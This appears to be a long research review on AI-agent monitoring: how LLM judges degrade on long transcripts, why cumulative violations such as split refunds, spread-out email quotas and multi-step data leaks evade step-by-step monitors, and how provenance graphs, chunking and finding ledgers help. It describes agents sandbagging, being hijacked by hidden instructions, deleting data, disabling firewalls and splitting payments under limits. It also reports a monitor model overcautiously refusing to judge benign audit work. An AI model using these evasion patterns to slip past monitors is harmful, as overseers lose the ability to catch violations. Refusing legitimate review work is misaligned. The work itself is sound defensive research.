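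The choice of test runs made a far bigger difference. On the 1,278 paired runs that Felicia and colleagues used for these comparisons, the judge caught 62% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean ones. On 216 runs built from new incident patterns, the same judge caught 95.4% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. The researchers think the clean runs in the larger set were unusually hard for the judge. A monitor's recall on someone else's benchmark can therefore differ greatly from its recall on a company's own transcripts.

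Showing only recent steps also has a cost, because a judge that sees five steps can't know about permission the user gave before them.

### Long transcripts can also cause false alarms

Giving a judge more history can make it flag more safe runs as well as more violations. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a judge that saw only the current step detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When it also saw the three previous steps, it detected 57.9% but wrongly flagged 47.1%. False alarms rose by about 9 points and detection by only about 5, so the judge became worse at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. Felicia and colleagues don't give false positive rates for each amount of history, so some of their judge's small gain in recall may also have come with more false alarms.

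*Paranoid Monitors* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When transcripts of a bank-transfer task were lengthened beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless transcripts as more suspicious, on average, than harmful ones.

These results are consistent with Martin and Roger's. Their prompts kept false alarms on clean transcripts low, so a monitor confused by a long transcript would mainly miss violations. With a looser prompt, the same confusion could produce extra flags. Evaluators therefore need to measure both recall and the false positive rate on transcripts of realistic length.

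### Monitors differ in how they handle length

Some studies find no steady decline in accuracy as transcripts get longer. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a small Qwen model had to find the faulty step in failed runs by several cooperating agents. On one dataset, its accuracy rose and fell with no clear pattern as run length increased. On the other, very long runs were particularly difficult.

*using chunked monitoring to detect deception in long …* (August 2026), a small course project from the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, found that the kind of violation mattered more than the length of the transcript. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, looked for sandbagging in 553 MALT transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. Recall rose with length when the agent had refused to do its task, perhaps because longer transcripts contained more refusals, but had no clear link to length for other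 kinds of sandbagging. In transcripts of about 55,000 tokens, the monitor caught about half of the refusals but almost none of the cases where the agent had deliberately solved only part of the problem. It caught none of the 17 cases where an agent gave up early, even when the researchers split the transcripts into chunks.

Sorting real transcripts by length and comparing recall can be misleading. If the longest transcripts happen to contain the most subtle violations, errors of judgment will look like an effect of length. Martin and Roger avoided this problem by keeping the harmful action the same and changing only the text around it.

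Averages over several monitors can also mislead. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested seven models as monitors for a service that handles many customers' data. The monitors had to decide whether an agent had given one customer a value that belonged to another. The leaked values looked just like genuine ones, so monitors that saw a single transcript did no better than chance, however long it was. Xu therefore showed the monitors two runs of the same request, with different data for the other customers in each, and told them to block the answer if the value changed between runs.

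Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64. Average accuracy fell smoothly, but only two of the seven monitors declined. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or gained up to 9. The two that declined went from near-perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this.

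Five steady results out of seven don't show that most monitors can handle 500,000 tokens, because these were older models and comparing one value across two runs is much simpler than searching a transcript for any kind of harm. All three of Martin and Roger's monitors got worse on far longer transcripts, but how much worse varied widely, so a company should repeat its tests on long transcripts whenever it changes the model.

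## Violations and grades that depend on several steps together

A monitor can recognise a planted harmful command by looking at the right step, but when an agent breaks a cumulative rule, there may be no single step that reveals the violation. The earlier agent that makes 40 refunds of $30 against a daily limit of $1,000 breaks the rule with its 34th refund, which takes the total from $990 to $1,020, but the record of that refund looks just like the record of the first.

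### Why one step isn't enough

A monitor that sees only the current step has to treat identical steps alike, so it can catch the breach only by flagging every $30 refund, even on days when the agent stays within its limit. A stronger model would do no better, because the total isn't in the text it reads.

Xu gives a general form of this limit. A monitor's *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of violations it flags and the share of harmless cases it passes. For any monitor,

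balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of harmful and harmless inputs differ. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Xu applies the bound to monitors that read one transcript, but it also holds for monitors that read one step. If the refund that breaks the limit looks like any other refund, TV is 0 and the monitor can't do better than chance.

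A quota on emails works the same way, except that old emails stop counting. If the limit is 100 emails to outside addresses in any 24 hours, an agent that sends 60 on Monday evening and 60 on Tuesday morning has broken it, even though it sent fewer than 100 on each calendar day. The monitor therefore has to track when the agent sent each recent email, as well as the total.

Sometimes even one agent's full transcript is not enough to detect a violation. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compare two rules for the same transfer. One refuses any transfer above 10 credits and needs only the amount in the request. The other refuses any transfer that would push the team's total spending for the last 24 hours past its limit. Suppose that limit is 10 credits and the team has spent 9 when two of its agents each request a 1-credit transfer. Either transfer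 alone would stay within the limit, but both together would bring the total to 11. Each agent's transcript shows only one permitted transfer, so a monitor has to add up spending by team instead of by agent. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded a budget.

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be sensitive together, which intelligence analysts call the *mosaic effect*. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies this in research agents, whose separate web searches can together reveal what is in a company's private documents. For example, an agent might look up a rival's share price, the rules on takeovers and the names of the rival's largest shareholders. Each search is unremarkable, but together they suggest a takeover bid. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines a related risk, in which an agent combines harmless results from several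 tools into a sensitive conclusion. In these cases, the monitor has to keep track of what each step revealed and work out what someone could infer from all of it, rather than compute a total.

The memory that a monitor carries from step to step is its *state*. How much state it needs depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the monitor has to remember |
|---|---|
| Refunds may not exceed $1,000 a day | The sum of the day's refunds, less any that the agent reversed |
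| No more than 100 outside emails in any 24 hours | The time of each email in the last 24 hours |
| No customer may get two refunds | Every customer who has had one |
| No shipping before payment | Which orders customers have paid for |
| No internal data to outsiders | Every document the agent has read, and which files contain material from it |

The first rule needs one number, while the last needs a map of how material moved between files, which can grow with every step.

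In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such memory in a system that checks actions before they run. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, a list of permitted tools has to allow any payment to anyone. A rule with memory can allow only payments that match a sender and an amount in the transactions the agent has just looked up. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, rules with memory excluded 62% to 85% of attacks by a fully hijacked agent, about twice as many as lists of tools did. Some of that gain comes from checking a payment's details, which a list of tools doesn't do, rather than from memory.

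Having the history doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 models follow 1,139 agent runs turn by turn, with the full history so far in view. In one run, a warning marks some files as critical, and the agent later orders a batch deletion that skips confirmation. The models had to stop each run after the first warning sign but before the harm became irreversible, and name the type of risk. The best model, GPT-4o, did this in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped 47% of runs too early and fewer than 1% too late, so they mostly erred towards false alarms. Several of these models are old, and the task tests foresight more than aggregation.

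### Tracking where a file came from

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor with the kind of memory described in the table's last row. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the auditor, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's rule only because the agent earlier put raw invoice rows in the file.

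They call a violation *local* if the request alone reveals it, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, and *cumulative* if someone has to relate the request to earlier steps. The monitor looks for both kinds without calling a language model. It works from a log of each tool call's actual arguments and effects, never from the agent's own description of them. From this log it builds a graph of which files came from which, and who received or gained access to them. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the history of everything that went into it:

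history of the new file ⊇ history of input 1 ∪ … ∪ history of input k

The raw invoice rows therefore remain in the history of report.csv and of any file the agent later makes from it. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor works out what the action would do, compares this with the user's rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that an action isn't treated as safe just because evidence is missing.

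In a test on 120 requests that broke a rule, the monitor flagged 38 of 40 local violations (95.0%) and 69 of 80 cumulative ones (86.2%), with "unknown" counted as a miss. It also flagged 5 of 120 harmless requests. The nine-point gap could easily be chance with numbers this small, though it makes sense that cumulative violations would be harder to detect. The rule-breaking requests were five variants each of 24 scripted attacks, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent cases would.

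The researchers got a much clearer result by removing parts of the monitor. Without the links between files, it flagged 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, and without its memory of the session it flagged only 16. A monitor with no history should catch these only by luck, so some history probably remained elsewhere in the system. When the monitor had the history but couldn't compare it with the user's rule, it flagged 30, and false alarms on harmless requests rose from 5 to 15. With parts of the log missing, it flagged 51.

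Hossain and colleagues also tested people. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 agent requests, half of which broke a rule. Four groups of 20 saw different approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Rule-breaking requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
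| The details, the user's rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the last screen, for example, the volunteer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The volunteer then had to decide whether that broke the rule.

The last two groups had the same facts, so the difference between them reflects how much combining the volunteers had to do themselves. Volunteers approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations with the log and 22 with the joined statement. Across all rule-breaking requests, the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the joined statement, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against, so the benefit is likely but not certain. Each group approved 7 of the 30 violations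 that depended on a chain of several steps.

These results suggest that a person who checks a monitor's flags will also overlook cumulative violations if they see only a transcript. A flag for a breached spending limit should therefore list the payments that together exceeded it. Real reviewers may do worse than the volunteers, because far fewer than half of real requests are violations and people get used to approving.

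### When the transcript lacks the deciding fact

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study rules that depend on facts outside the transcript. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to read an overview written for partners, then an internal quarterly report, and then to email a combined summary to an outside partner. The agent is allowed to read both documents, but the email breaks a rule because the company restricts the quarterly report to insiders. Nothing in the report's text shows this restriction. Wu and Gong call this kind of violation *accumulated session leakage*.

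Their checker, Sentinel, uses a company directory that records how confidential each document is, who may see it, and whether each contact is inside or outside the company. Sentinel lets the agent read any document and keeps a list of those read during the session. When the agent tries to send an email, Sentinel treats material from every listed document as flowing to the recipient and checks each flow against its rules. In the example, the overview passes and the quarterly report fails, so Sentinel blocks the email.

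Wu and Gong ran five models as agents on 120 cases, half of them designed to lead to a violation, and reviewed all 600 transcripts by hand. The agents broke a rule in 90% to 98% of the risky cases, depending on the model. Sentinel caught 267 of the 304 violations (88%) and raised five false alarms. A simple filter that searched for words such as "salary" and for amounts of money caught only 40%.

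Thirteen of the 37 misses came from supposedly safe cases in which the agent did something unexpected. The other 24 were mostly accumulated leakage or actions on important items, such as deleting an email thread about a live legal matter. In 10 of those 24, Sentinel had asked for clarification instead of blocking the action. These counted as misses, although in practice a person would have had a chance to stop the action.

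Accumulated leakage is difficult to check because the verdict depends on everything the agent has read, a list that grows during the session. Sentinel's list also doesn't record which document's contents went into which message. Wu and Gong suggest replacing it with a graph of sources, much like the one Hossain and colleagues use. They attribute the 24 misses on risky cases to situations their rules didn't cover. The list's limitation probably doesn't explain these misses, because a checker that treats every message as containing everything the agent has read should err towards false alarms.

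The simple list could be a serious problem for a monitor that has to report a count. If an agent reads one restricted file at step 10 and then sends 50 unrelated emails to outsiders, Sentinel's method would treat all 50 as leaks. Blocking the first email might be a sensible precaution, but reporting 50 leaks would be badly wrong.

The directory matters as much as the list. In a simulation, deleting a random half of the directory's entries reduced recall of the designed violations from 100% to 52%. A language model that read the same transcripts without the directory would have to guess, even if it combined the steps well.

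### A judge for an ordering agent

A judge's grade can depend on several steps too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. They tested it for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations in which the customer spoke five to nine times. A language model judged each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. Human reviewers then read the full conversations and tool calls, and the recurring faults they recorded served as the ground truth.

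In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that the reviewers found. In another, the gate passed all 100 conversations, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues then sorted examples by how much of the conversation someone needs to see to recognise the fault.

| Fault | What shows it | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic, or a reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
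| A wrong price or total | One turn, checked against the cart | Low |
| An item in the cart that the customer never ordered | Several turns | Low |
| An order placed without clear confirmation, or a confirmation that fails | Several turns | Very low |
| Losing track of which order the customer is confirming | The whole conversation | Almost none |

In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, says they just remembered a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's last reply can be friendly and fluent, but to see the problem, the judge has to compare the allergy with the items the customer ordered earlier.

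The pattern in the table is plausible, but the last column gives ratings instead of measured percentages. The overall figures are also imprecise. The first batch had only nine faults, so detecting two of them is compatible with a true recall from 6% to 55%.

### Faults with no category

Zhang and colleagues blame most of the misses on the scoring system. The judge could mark a conversation down only for problems with the customer's intent, the brand's voice or personalisation. Of the 30 recurring faults across all their batches, 15 involved things the judge had no category for, such as safety, keeping track of the order and asking for confirmation. The gate also did not use the judge's scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check.

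The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug, and it did so in 125 of 220 conversations. A keyword search found that 114 of these notes described problems with the confirmation step or the cart. The judge scored 113 of the 114 as brand-voice faults, and none of the 125 conversations failed.

This is why the gate passed everything. Its recall of 0 out of 23 does not measure how well the model combined information across turns, because no score could have changed the verdict.

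It is less clear whether the judge noticed the faults, because the researchers don't match its notes to the defects that people confirmed. Many of the notes may be false alarms. Two annotators independently labelled 80 of the generated conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined total of 16 conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of its conversations. If the two sets are comparable, neither annotator would have found a defect in about 65% or more of the conversations with notes. Some of those notes could still be right, since each annotator missed defects that the other found.

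The missing categories also distort any ranking of the faults. In the log built from the judge's scores, brand voice was the most common kind of fault, with 43 of 74 entries. The human reviewers put only 7 of the 30 recurring faults in that category. Even a correct count of the judge's labels would have directed the company's engineers to the wrong problem.

Zhang and colleagues predict that adding categories would get more faults labelled correctly but recover few that depend on several turns. They recommend handling these with a judge that compares the cart, the proposed order and any allergies before and after each turn. They have not yet tested either change.

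Another study, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that clearer rules are enough. It examined simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In 11 conversations, the agent changed a record when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when it had the policy document or the full transcript. A judge built on the strongest model passed 6. When given the policy document, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. The policy seems to have made it stricter without making it much better at distinguishing violations from correct actions, although 11 cases are too few to be sure.

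### Separating aggregation from other causes

A monitor can miss a cumulative violation because it lacks a fact, has an unclear rule, overlooks a step, or has everything it needs and combines it wrongly. Only the last is an aggregation error, and most of the studies above can't isolate it. Wu and Gong withheld facts from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues' judge had no suitable categories. Hossain and colleagues showed that a monitor needs memory, but their monitor was ordinary software, so its recall doesn't show how well a language model would use the same memory. Their comparison of approval screens tested people rather than language models, but it comes closer to isolating aggregation errors because both groups had the same rule and facts.

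Xu's experiments tested the effects of missing facts and missing instructions separately. Models averaged 68.2% when they had the correct value but no instruction on how to use it, on a test where guessing scores 50%. They averaged 50.4% when they had the instruction but had to imagine the value. With both, all six models scored 100%. A monitor's prompt should therefore supply the facts and state which comparison to make. However, comparing two values is much easier than keeping a total over hundreds of steps.

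The best evidence that combining steps is itself hard for language models comes from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026). The paper used explicit rules about the order of events, similar to "do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed". The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in simulated environments. Some models judged the whole log, while others only labelled what happened at each step, and software then applied the rule to the labels.

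After each step, the software rewrites the rule as whatever the agent still has to satisfy. The shipping rule stays the same until a label records a payment or a shipment. If payment comes first, the rule is satisfied and the software removes it. If shipping comes first, the agent has broken the rule. The rewritten rule is the only state the software needs to keep between steps.

Small models that labelled steps for this software matched or beat the strongest models that judged whole logs by themselves. In controlled experiments, language models also became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and event types grew, declines that unclear rules can't easily explain.

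But these rules concern order, and their logic has no arithmetic. To enforce a daily spending limit this way, whatever labels each payment would already need to have the day's total. None of these studies gives a language model a clear limit and the amount of every payment, then varies only the number of payments. The closest evidence is the earlier test in which Qwen3-32B counted 14 events in an agent's history without error but often miscounted 53. It suggests that a single pass may be adequate for a limit that a dozen large refunds would break, but not for a limit that only hundreds of small refunds would break.

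## Splitting the transcript and recording findings before judging

A monitor that can count a dozen events but not several hundred may still handle a long transcript if software gives it a dozen events at a time. The software splits the transcript into *chunks* and adds the context the monitor needs to judge each one. The monitor labels the steps in each chunk and records every finding with its step number and a short quotation. The software then merges the records and removes duplicates, and a judge or a fixed rule determines the verdict from the remaining records.

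### When splitting helps

In the earlier test of GPT-4.1 mini on 553 MALT transcripts, the monitor also read each transcript in chunks of 20 messages, and the highest chunk score was used as the score for the run. Chunking caught about 93% of the partly solved problems that the monitor had missed when it read whole transcripts, 86% of the missed cases in which the agent pretended to be a weaker model, and 45% of the missed refusals. It lost only one case that the whole-transcript monitor had caught, and it raised no false alarms on 293 harmless transcripts. These results are evidence that chunking helps a monitor notice misbehaviour, but they don't show whether it helps with counting, because the highest chunk score indicates only whether a run contained sandbagging.

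Splitting also has drawbacks. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, trace the errors in a split task to three causes: the model misreads its part, the part lacks information that lies elsewhere, or the results are merged incorrectly. Smaller parts reduce misreading, but they leave out more context and need more merging.

Their tests on texts of 128,000 tokens show both effects. In one task, the model had to find, for example, the second-smallest number in a long list. GPT-4o mini was right 11% of the time with the whole list and 55% of the time with chunks of 32,000 tokens, which beat the stronger GPT-4o's 33% with the whole list. In another task, the model had to work out which character's name the researchers had removed from a script. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 17% with chunks of 64,000 tokens to 4% with chunks of 1,000, because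 the clues were spread throughout the script. These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on long texts, so they probably gain less from splitting.

Rules for agents also differ in how much of the transcript a judge needs to see. A judge can spot a forbidden command in a single step, but may need the whole run to spot a contradiction in the agent's account of its work. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other evaluators, recommend splitting long transcripts into chunks, partly because models often struggle with counts in them. But they scanned whole transcripts for refusals, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

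### Where to cut

The simplest method is to cut the transcript after a fixed number of tokens, but this can leave a tool call at the end of one part and its result at the start of the next. For example, one part might contain a delete command without the result showing whether it succeeded. According to *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which describes a system for judging coding agents' runs, such cuts lead to invented or unfairly harsh assessments. The system sets a minimum and a maximum length for each part and cuts at a point that keeps each action with its result. If it finds no such point, it cuts at the maximum length.

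Sandlund uses a different rule, which assigns each item to the part whose range it starts in. If the range ends in the middle of an item, the model reads on, 200 tokens at a time, until the item is complete. The next part excludes that item, so every item is assigned to exactly one part.

The best length for a part depends on the model and the task. Xu and colleagues suggest trying each candidate length on a few documents. In question answering and summarising, five documents per length were enough to identify the best length in four of six cases, while three were enough in only one. A monitor needs a larger trial, because five transcripts may contain hardly any violations. It also needs a new trial when the model changes, because length affected the seven monitors in Xu's separate test so differently.

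Parts of fifty steps are a reasonable first try if at most a dozen or so steps in each part are likely to be relevant to the rule. Shorter parts are safer when nearly every step is relevant, as when the rule concerns a rate over all code changes.

### What each part needs to know

Each part of a split transcript needs the policy, the definition of one violation and the user's task. *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for models' written reasoning, repeats its task description and criteria in every window and fills the remaining space with the reasoning. Its training windows hold 33,024 tokens, and neighbouring windows share about 6,144 tokens, so the text just before a cut also appears in the next window.

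This *overlap* doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues added a 1,000-token overlap to Llama 3.1 70B's chunks, most scores barely changed, and one question-answering score fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Overlap is more useful for monitoring than for answering questions about a novel, because an agent's violation often consists of two or three neighbouring steps. But a chunk with overlap still won't include a permission that the user gave 200 steps earlier.

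The software can first run a pass over the user's messages alone, which are usually a small share of the transcript, and list each permission with the step at which the user gave it. Every later call then receives this list. The step numbers keep the monitor from excusing an action with a permission the user gave afterward.

Ready-made tools may not supply this context by default. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source library for scanning transcripts. As Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes, the library splits a transcript only when it is too long for the scanning model, and it fills up to 80% of the model's available context with each segment. With a one-million-token model, a segment could therefore hold up to 800,000 tokens, as much text as the routine work that caused so many misses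 in Martin and Roger's tests. Users can set a smaller limit. The library scans each segment separately with the same prompt, so a permission in the first segment is missing from the second unless the user adds it. It also leaves out system messages by default, which may contain the agent's rules.

### Recording findings

The monitor should return a list of findings for each part, not a number. For the agent in the first section, which sent three forbidden delete commands and then switched off the firewall, the ledger might look like this:

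| Step | Rule | Target | Outcome | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No deleting live data | Orders table | Refused | "DELETE FROM orders" |
| 41 | No deleting live data | Orders table | Refused | "DELETE FROM orders" |
| 42 | No deleting live data | Orders table | Succeeded | "DELETE FROM orders" |
| 60 | Firewall stays on | Main server | Succeeded, reversed at step 70 | "ufw disable" |

Dubois and colleagues report that models sometimes claim to have found content that clearly isn't there, and that requiring them to cite the passage reduces such claims. Software can also check each quotation with little computation by searching for it in the step that the monitor named, and return the finding to the monitor if the quotation doesn't match. This catches invented findings, but not real quotations that the monitor has misjudged.

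The step numbers have to run through the whole transcript. If each part starts again at 1, step 12 of one part and step 12 of another will look like the same event. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* provides numbering that continues across segments and links the model's citations to the original messages. The library can also make a model return a structured list of findings. In an example in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, each finding has a category and a reason that cites message numbers. *Transect* (2026) similarly links reports on long evaluation runs to the source so that a reviewer can look up the original passage.

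To save tokens, Dubois and colleagues suggest letting a scanner stop as soon as it finds what it is looking for. This suits an alarm, but it can make a count too low because each part of the transcript can then add at most one violation to the total. To calculate a rate, the list of findings must also include the harmless cases, such as code changes that the agent did test.

Failed calls need an entry too. In Sandlund's system, a model that runs out of space or gives no answer returns an explicit error message. A monitor's software should also record an error and run that part of the transcript again, because an empty list would look as if the model had checked that part and found nothing.

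### A violation on the boundary

Suppose a policy forbids sending customer data outside the company. At step 50, the last step in the first part of the transcript, the agent copies the customer table into report.csv. At step 51, it emails the file to an outside address. The company defines this as one violation, but the total counted depends on how the software splits the transcript and merges the parts.

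| Method | Part 1 reports | Part 2 reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, lenient monitor | Nothing, as the agent may copy data | Nothing, as the file looks ordinary | 0 |
| No overlap, suspicious monitor | A possible leak | A possible leak | 2 |
| Overlap, findings without step numbers | Customer table emailed out | Customer table emailed out | 2 |
| Overlap, findings with step numbers | Leak completed at step 51 | Leak completed at step 51 | 1 |

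Without overlap, the monitor could also report one violation by luck, if it flagged only one of the parts. With five extra steps on each side of the cut, part 1 runs to step 55 and part 2 begins at step 46, so both parts contain the whole violation. Overlap makes the violation visible but also creates a duplicate, which is removed using the step number.

For this to work, the instructions must state which step number to record when a violation spans several steps. Otherwise the monitor may record the same violation at step 50 in one part and step 51 in the other. The step that completes the violation is a good choice, because the monitor can't be sure of the violation until it has seen that step.

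Matching findings by their wording is riskier. If the agent emailed the file again at step 53, both findings would read "customer table emailed out", and software that compared only the wording would merge two violations into one. Inspect Scout's built-in "union" method, which removes repeated values from a list, would do the same if the values were only rule names.

The monitor can also apply Sandlund's ownership rule to violations. Part 1 then reports only violations completed at steps 1 to 50, part 2 reports only those completed at steps 51 to 100, and the extra steps are only context. Each step therefore gets exactly one label. If the software instead accepts a flag from either part, the monitor has two chances to falsely flag each shared step. In a clean transcript of 1,000 steps, cut into 20 parts, the parts share 190 steps. With a 2% false positive rate and independent errors, the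 expected number of false flags would rise from 20 to about 24.

Splitting also makes it harder to recognise an agent's recap of an earlier violation, because a monitor that reads only the last part sees the recap but not the original command. It is safer to count only tool calls as violations and treat the agent's statements as leads to check.

Some repeats are separate events that belong together. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) use software to group important findings when the target, the identifiers and the relevant part of the task match. Each group becomes one record that lists every step involved and whether the agent later reversed the action. The ledger above would yield one record for the delete commands (steps 40, 41 and 42) and one for the firewall. The company can then count either steps or episodes without rereading the transcript.

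### Tree reduction and sequential folds

Software can combine the parts in two main ways. In a *tree reduction*, the monitor handles each part separately, and the software repeatedly merges the results in pairs until one is left. In a *sequential fold*, the monitor reads the first part, writes down what it needs to remember, and passes these notes to a new call that reads the second part. Each call updates the notes until the transcript ends.

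A tree reduction suits counts, sums and maximums because how the parts are grouped doesn't affect the result. It can process all the parts at the same time. A fold suits questions about order. Sandlund's training examples for folds include finding the longest unbroken run of marked records and finding the first record at which a running total passes a threshold. The second is the same problem as finding the refund that broke a daily limit.

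A fold is slower because each call has to wait for the previous one. An early mistake can also affect every later part. For example, if the notes from part 2 omit the user's approval of an outside address, the monitor may flag every later email to that address.

In both methods, each part has to return enough information for the merge. To find the second-smallest number in a list, Xu and colleagues' system asks each chunk for its two smallest numbers, since both could come from the same chunk. Rankings need even more. Suppose a transcript has three parts with these violations:

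| Rule | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If each part returned only its most frequent violation, the merged result would contain A, C and D but not B, the most frequent overall. Sandlund blames a similar loss of information for his model's low score on naming the ten most common words in very long lists. The model passed on shortened tallies, which could omit common words as the lists grew.

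Some questions about order also work with a tree if each part returns one more number. Take a rule that an agent may never have more than $800 in unpaid orders. Each part can return the net change in unpaid orders, s, and the highest level reached since the part began, p. For two neighbouring parts,

highest level overall = max(p₁, s₁ + p₂)

If unpaid orders peak at $700 in part 1 and end it at $400, then rise by up to $500 in part 2, the highest level is $900. This breaks the rule, although neither part shows it alone. When only the arithmetic depends on order, the monitor can therefore often still process the parts in parallel. It needs a fold mainly when earlier events change how it should label a later step.

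By default, Inspect Scout averages numeric results from the segments of a split transcript, which can make a count wrong. If three segments contain 4, 3 and 5 violations, it reports 4 instead of 12. For structured answers, it keeps the last segment's result by default. *Scanner Tools* lists nine built-in methods for combining segments by a fixed rule, including the mean, the maximum and the majority, but no sum. Users who want a total have to write their own method, which the library allows.

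### A model trained to split its own work

Sandlund tested whether a model can manage the splitting itself. He gave a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one tool for reading a chosen range of the document and another for starting a fresh copy of itself with written instructions. Each copy could handle only 8,000 tokens, including its instructions, the text it read and its answer. Each copy returned only its final answer to the model that had started it.

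Sandlund trained the small model on artificial examples of tree reductions and folds, in documents of at most 14,000 tokens. On Oolong, the model scored 11 points below GPT-5.4 at 10,000 tokens but roughly matched it from 40,000 tokens on, although GPT-5.4 had the whole document in its context. The comparison is rough because there were 30 questions at each length, and the small model was 9 points behind at 160,000 tokens but 1 point behind at 320,000.

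The scores on counting questions, which are more informative, fell only from 45 out of 100 at 10,000 tokens to 40 at 320,000. Splitting seems to have removed most of the effect of length, but the model still counted badly. Sandlund attributes the remaining decline on Oolong to labelling errors and merging errors that compound as documents grow. A transcript in 20 parts needs 19 pairwise merges. If a model has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each merge, all 19 are correct 83% of the time. With 100 parts and 99 merges, this falls to 37%. Ordinary code can do these merges without such errors.

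Models without this training used the tools poorly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the untrained Qwen model sometimes tried to read the whole document in one context, even when it couldn't fit, and sometimes passed the original question on unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned ranges of the document to its copies, but it started so many copies that a test of 100 questions cost more than $300, and it still overcounted. Newer models may delegate better, but until a particular monitor has been shown to do so, it is safer for software to set the split and the instructions in advance.

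### Judging from the ledger

The simplest rule is to flag a transcript if the monitor flags any part of it, but false alarms then accumulate as transcripts get longer, as they did for the step-by-step monitors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Judging the merged findings together makes it possible to reject the false ones.

*Paranoid Monitors* tested this separation on the bank-transfer task, where long transcripts had led standard monitors to rate harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. One model read the transcript and wrote a neutral ledger of relevant facts. A second model saw only the ledger and rated how suspicious the run was from 1 to 5. The tests covered seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, four kinds of violation, and transcripts from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens.

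The main measure was the average score of harmful runs minus that of matching harmless runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whole transcripts, this gap shrank to almost zero beyond 50,000 tokens. With the ledger, it stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. The gain was most consistent for a rule about what the agent could spend money on, where the ledger helped all seven models. Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, gained little on the more complex violations.

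The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the ledger. The whole-transcript monitor had general instructions to look for anything that would concern the user, while the model writing the ledger had separate instructions for each kind of violation. Some of the improvement could come from these more specific instructions, which a company with a written policy can put into its monitor's prompt with or without a ledger.

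The ledger also introduced refusals. In one kind of violation, the agent made three payments of $3,100 instead of one forbidden payment of $9,500. Haiku 4.5 refused to judge all of these transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and most of the longer ones, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request for help with money laundering. Neutral wording in the ledger's instructions prevented the refusals, but in some cases the resulting ledger made the payments look routine, and the judge gave those transcripts low scores.

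The remedy is probably to keep the wording neutral but record more facts. The entry "Three payments of $3,100" gives the judge little reason to flag the payments. Adding that all three went to the same recipient within an hour, and that the limit for one payment is $9,000, makes the pattern visible without calling it suspicious. The judge's instructions should also state the rule, so that it is clear what to compare.

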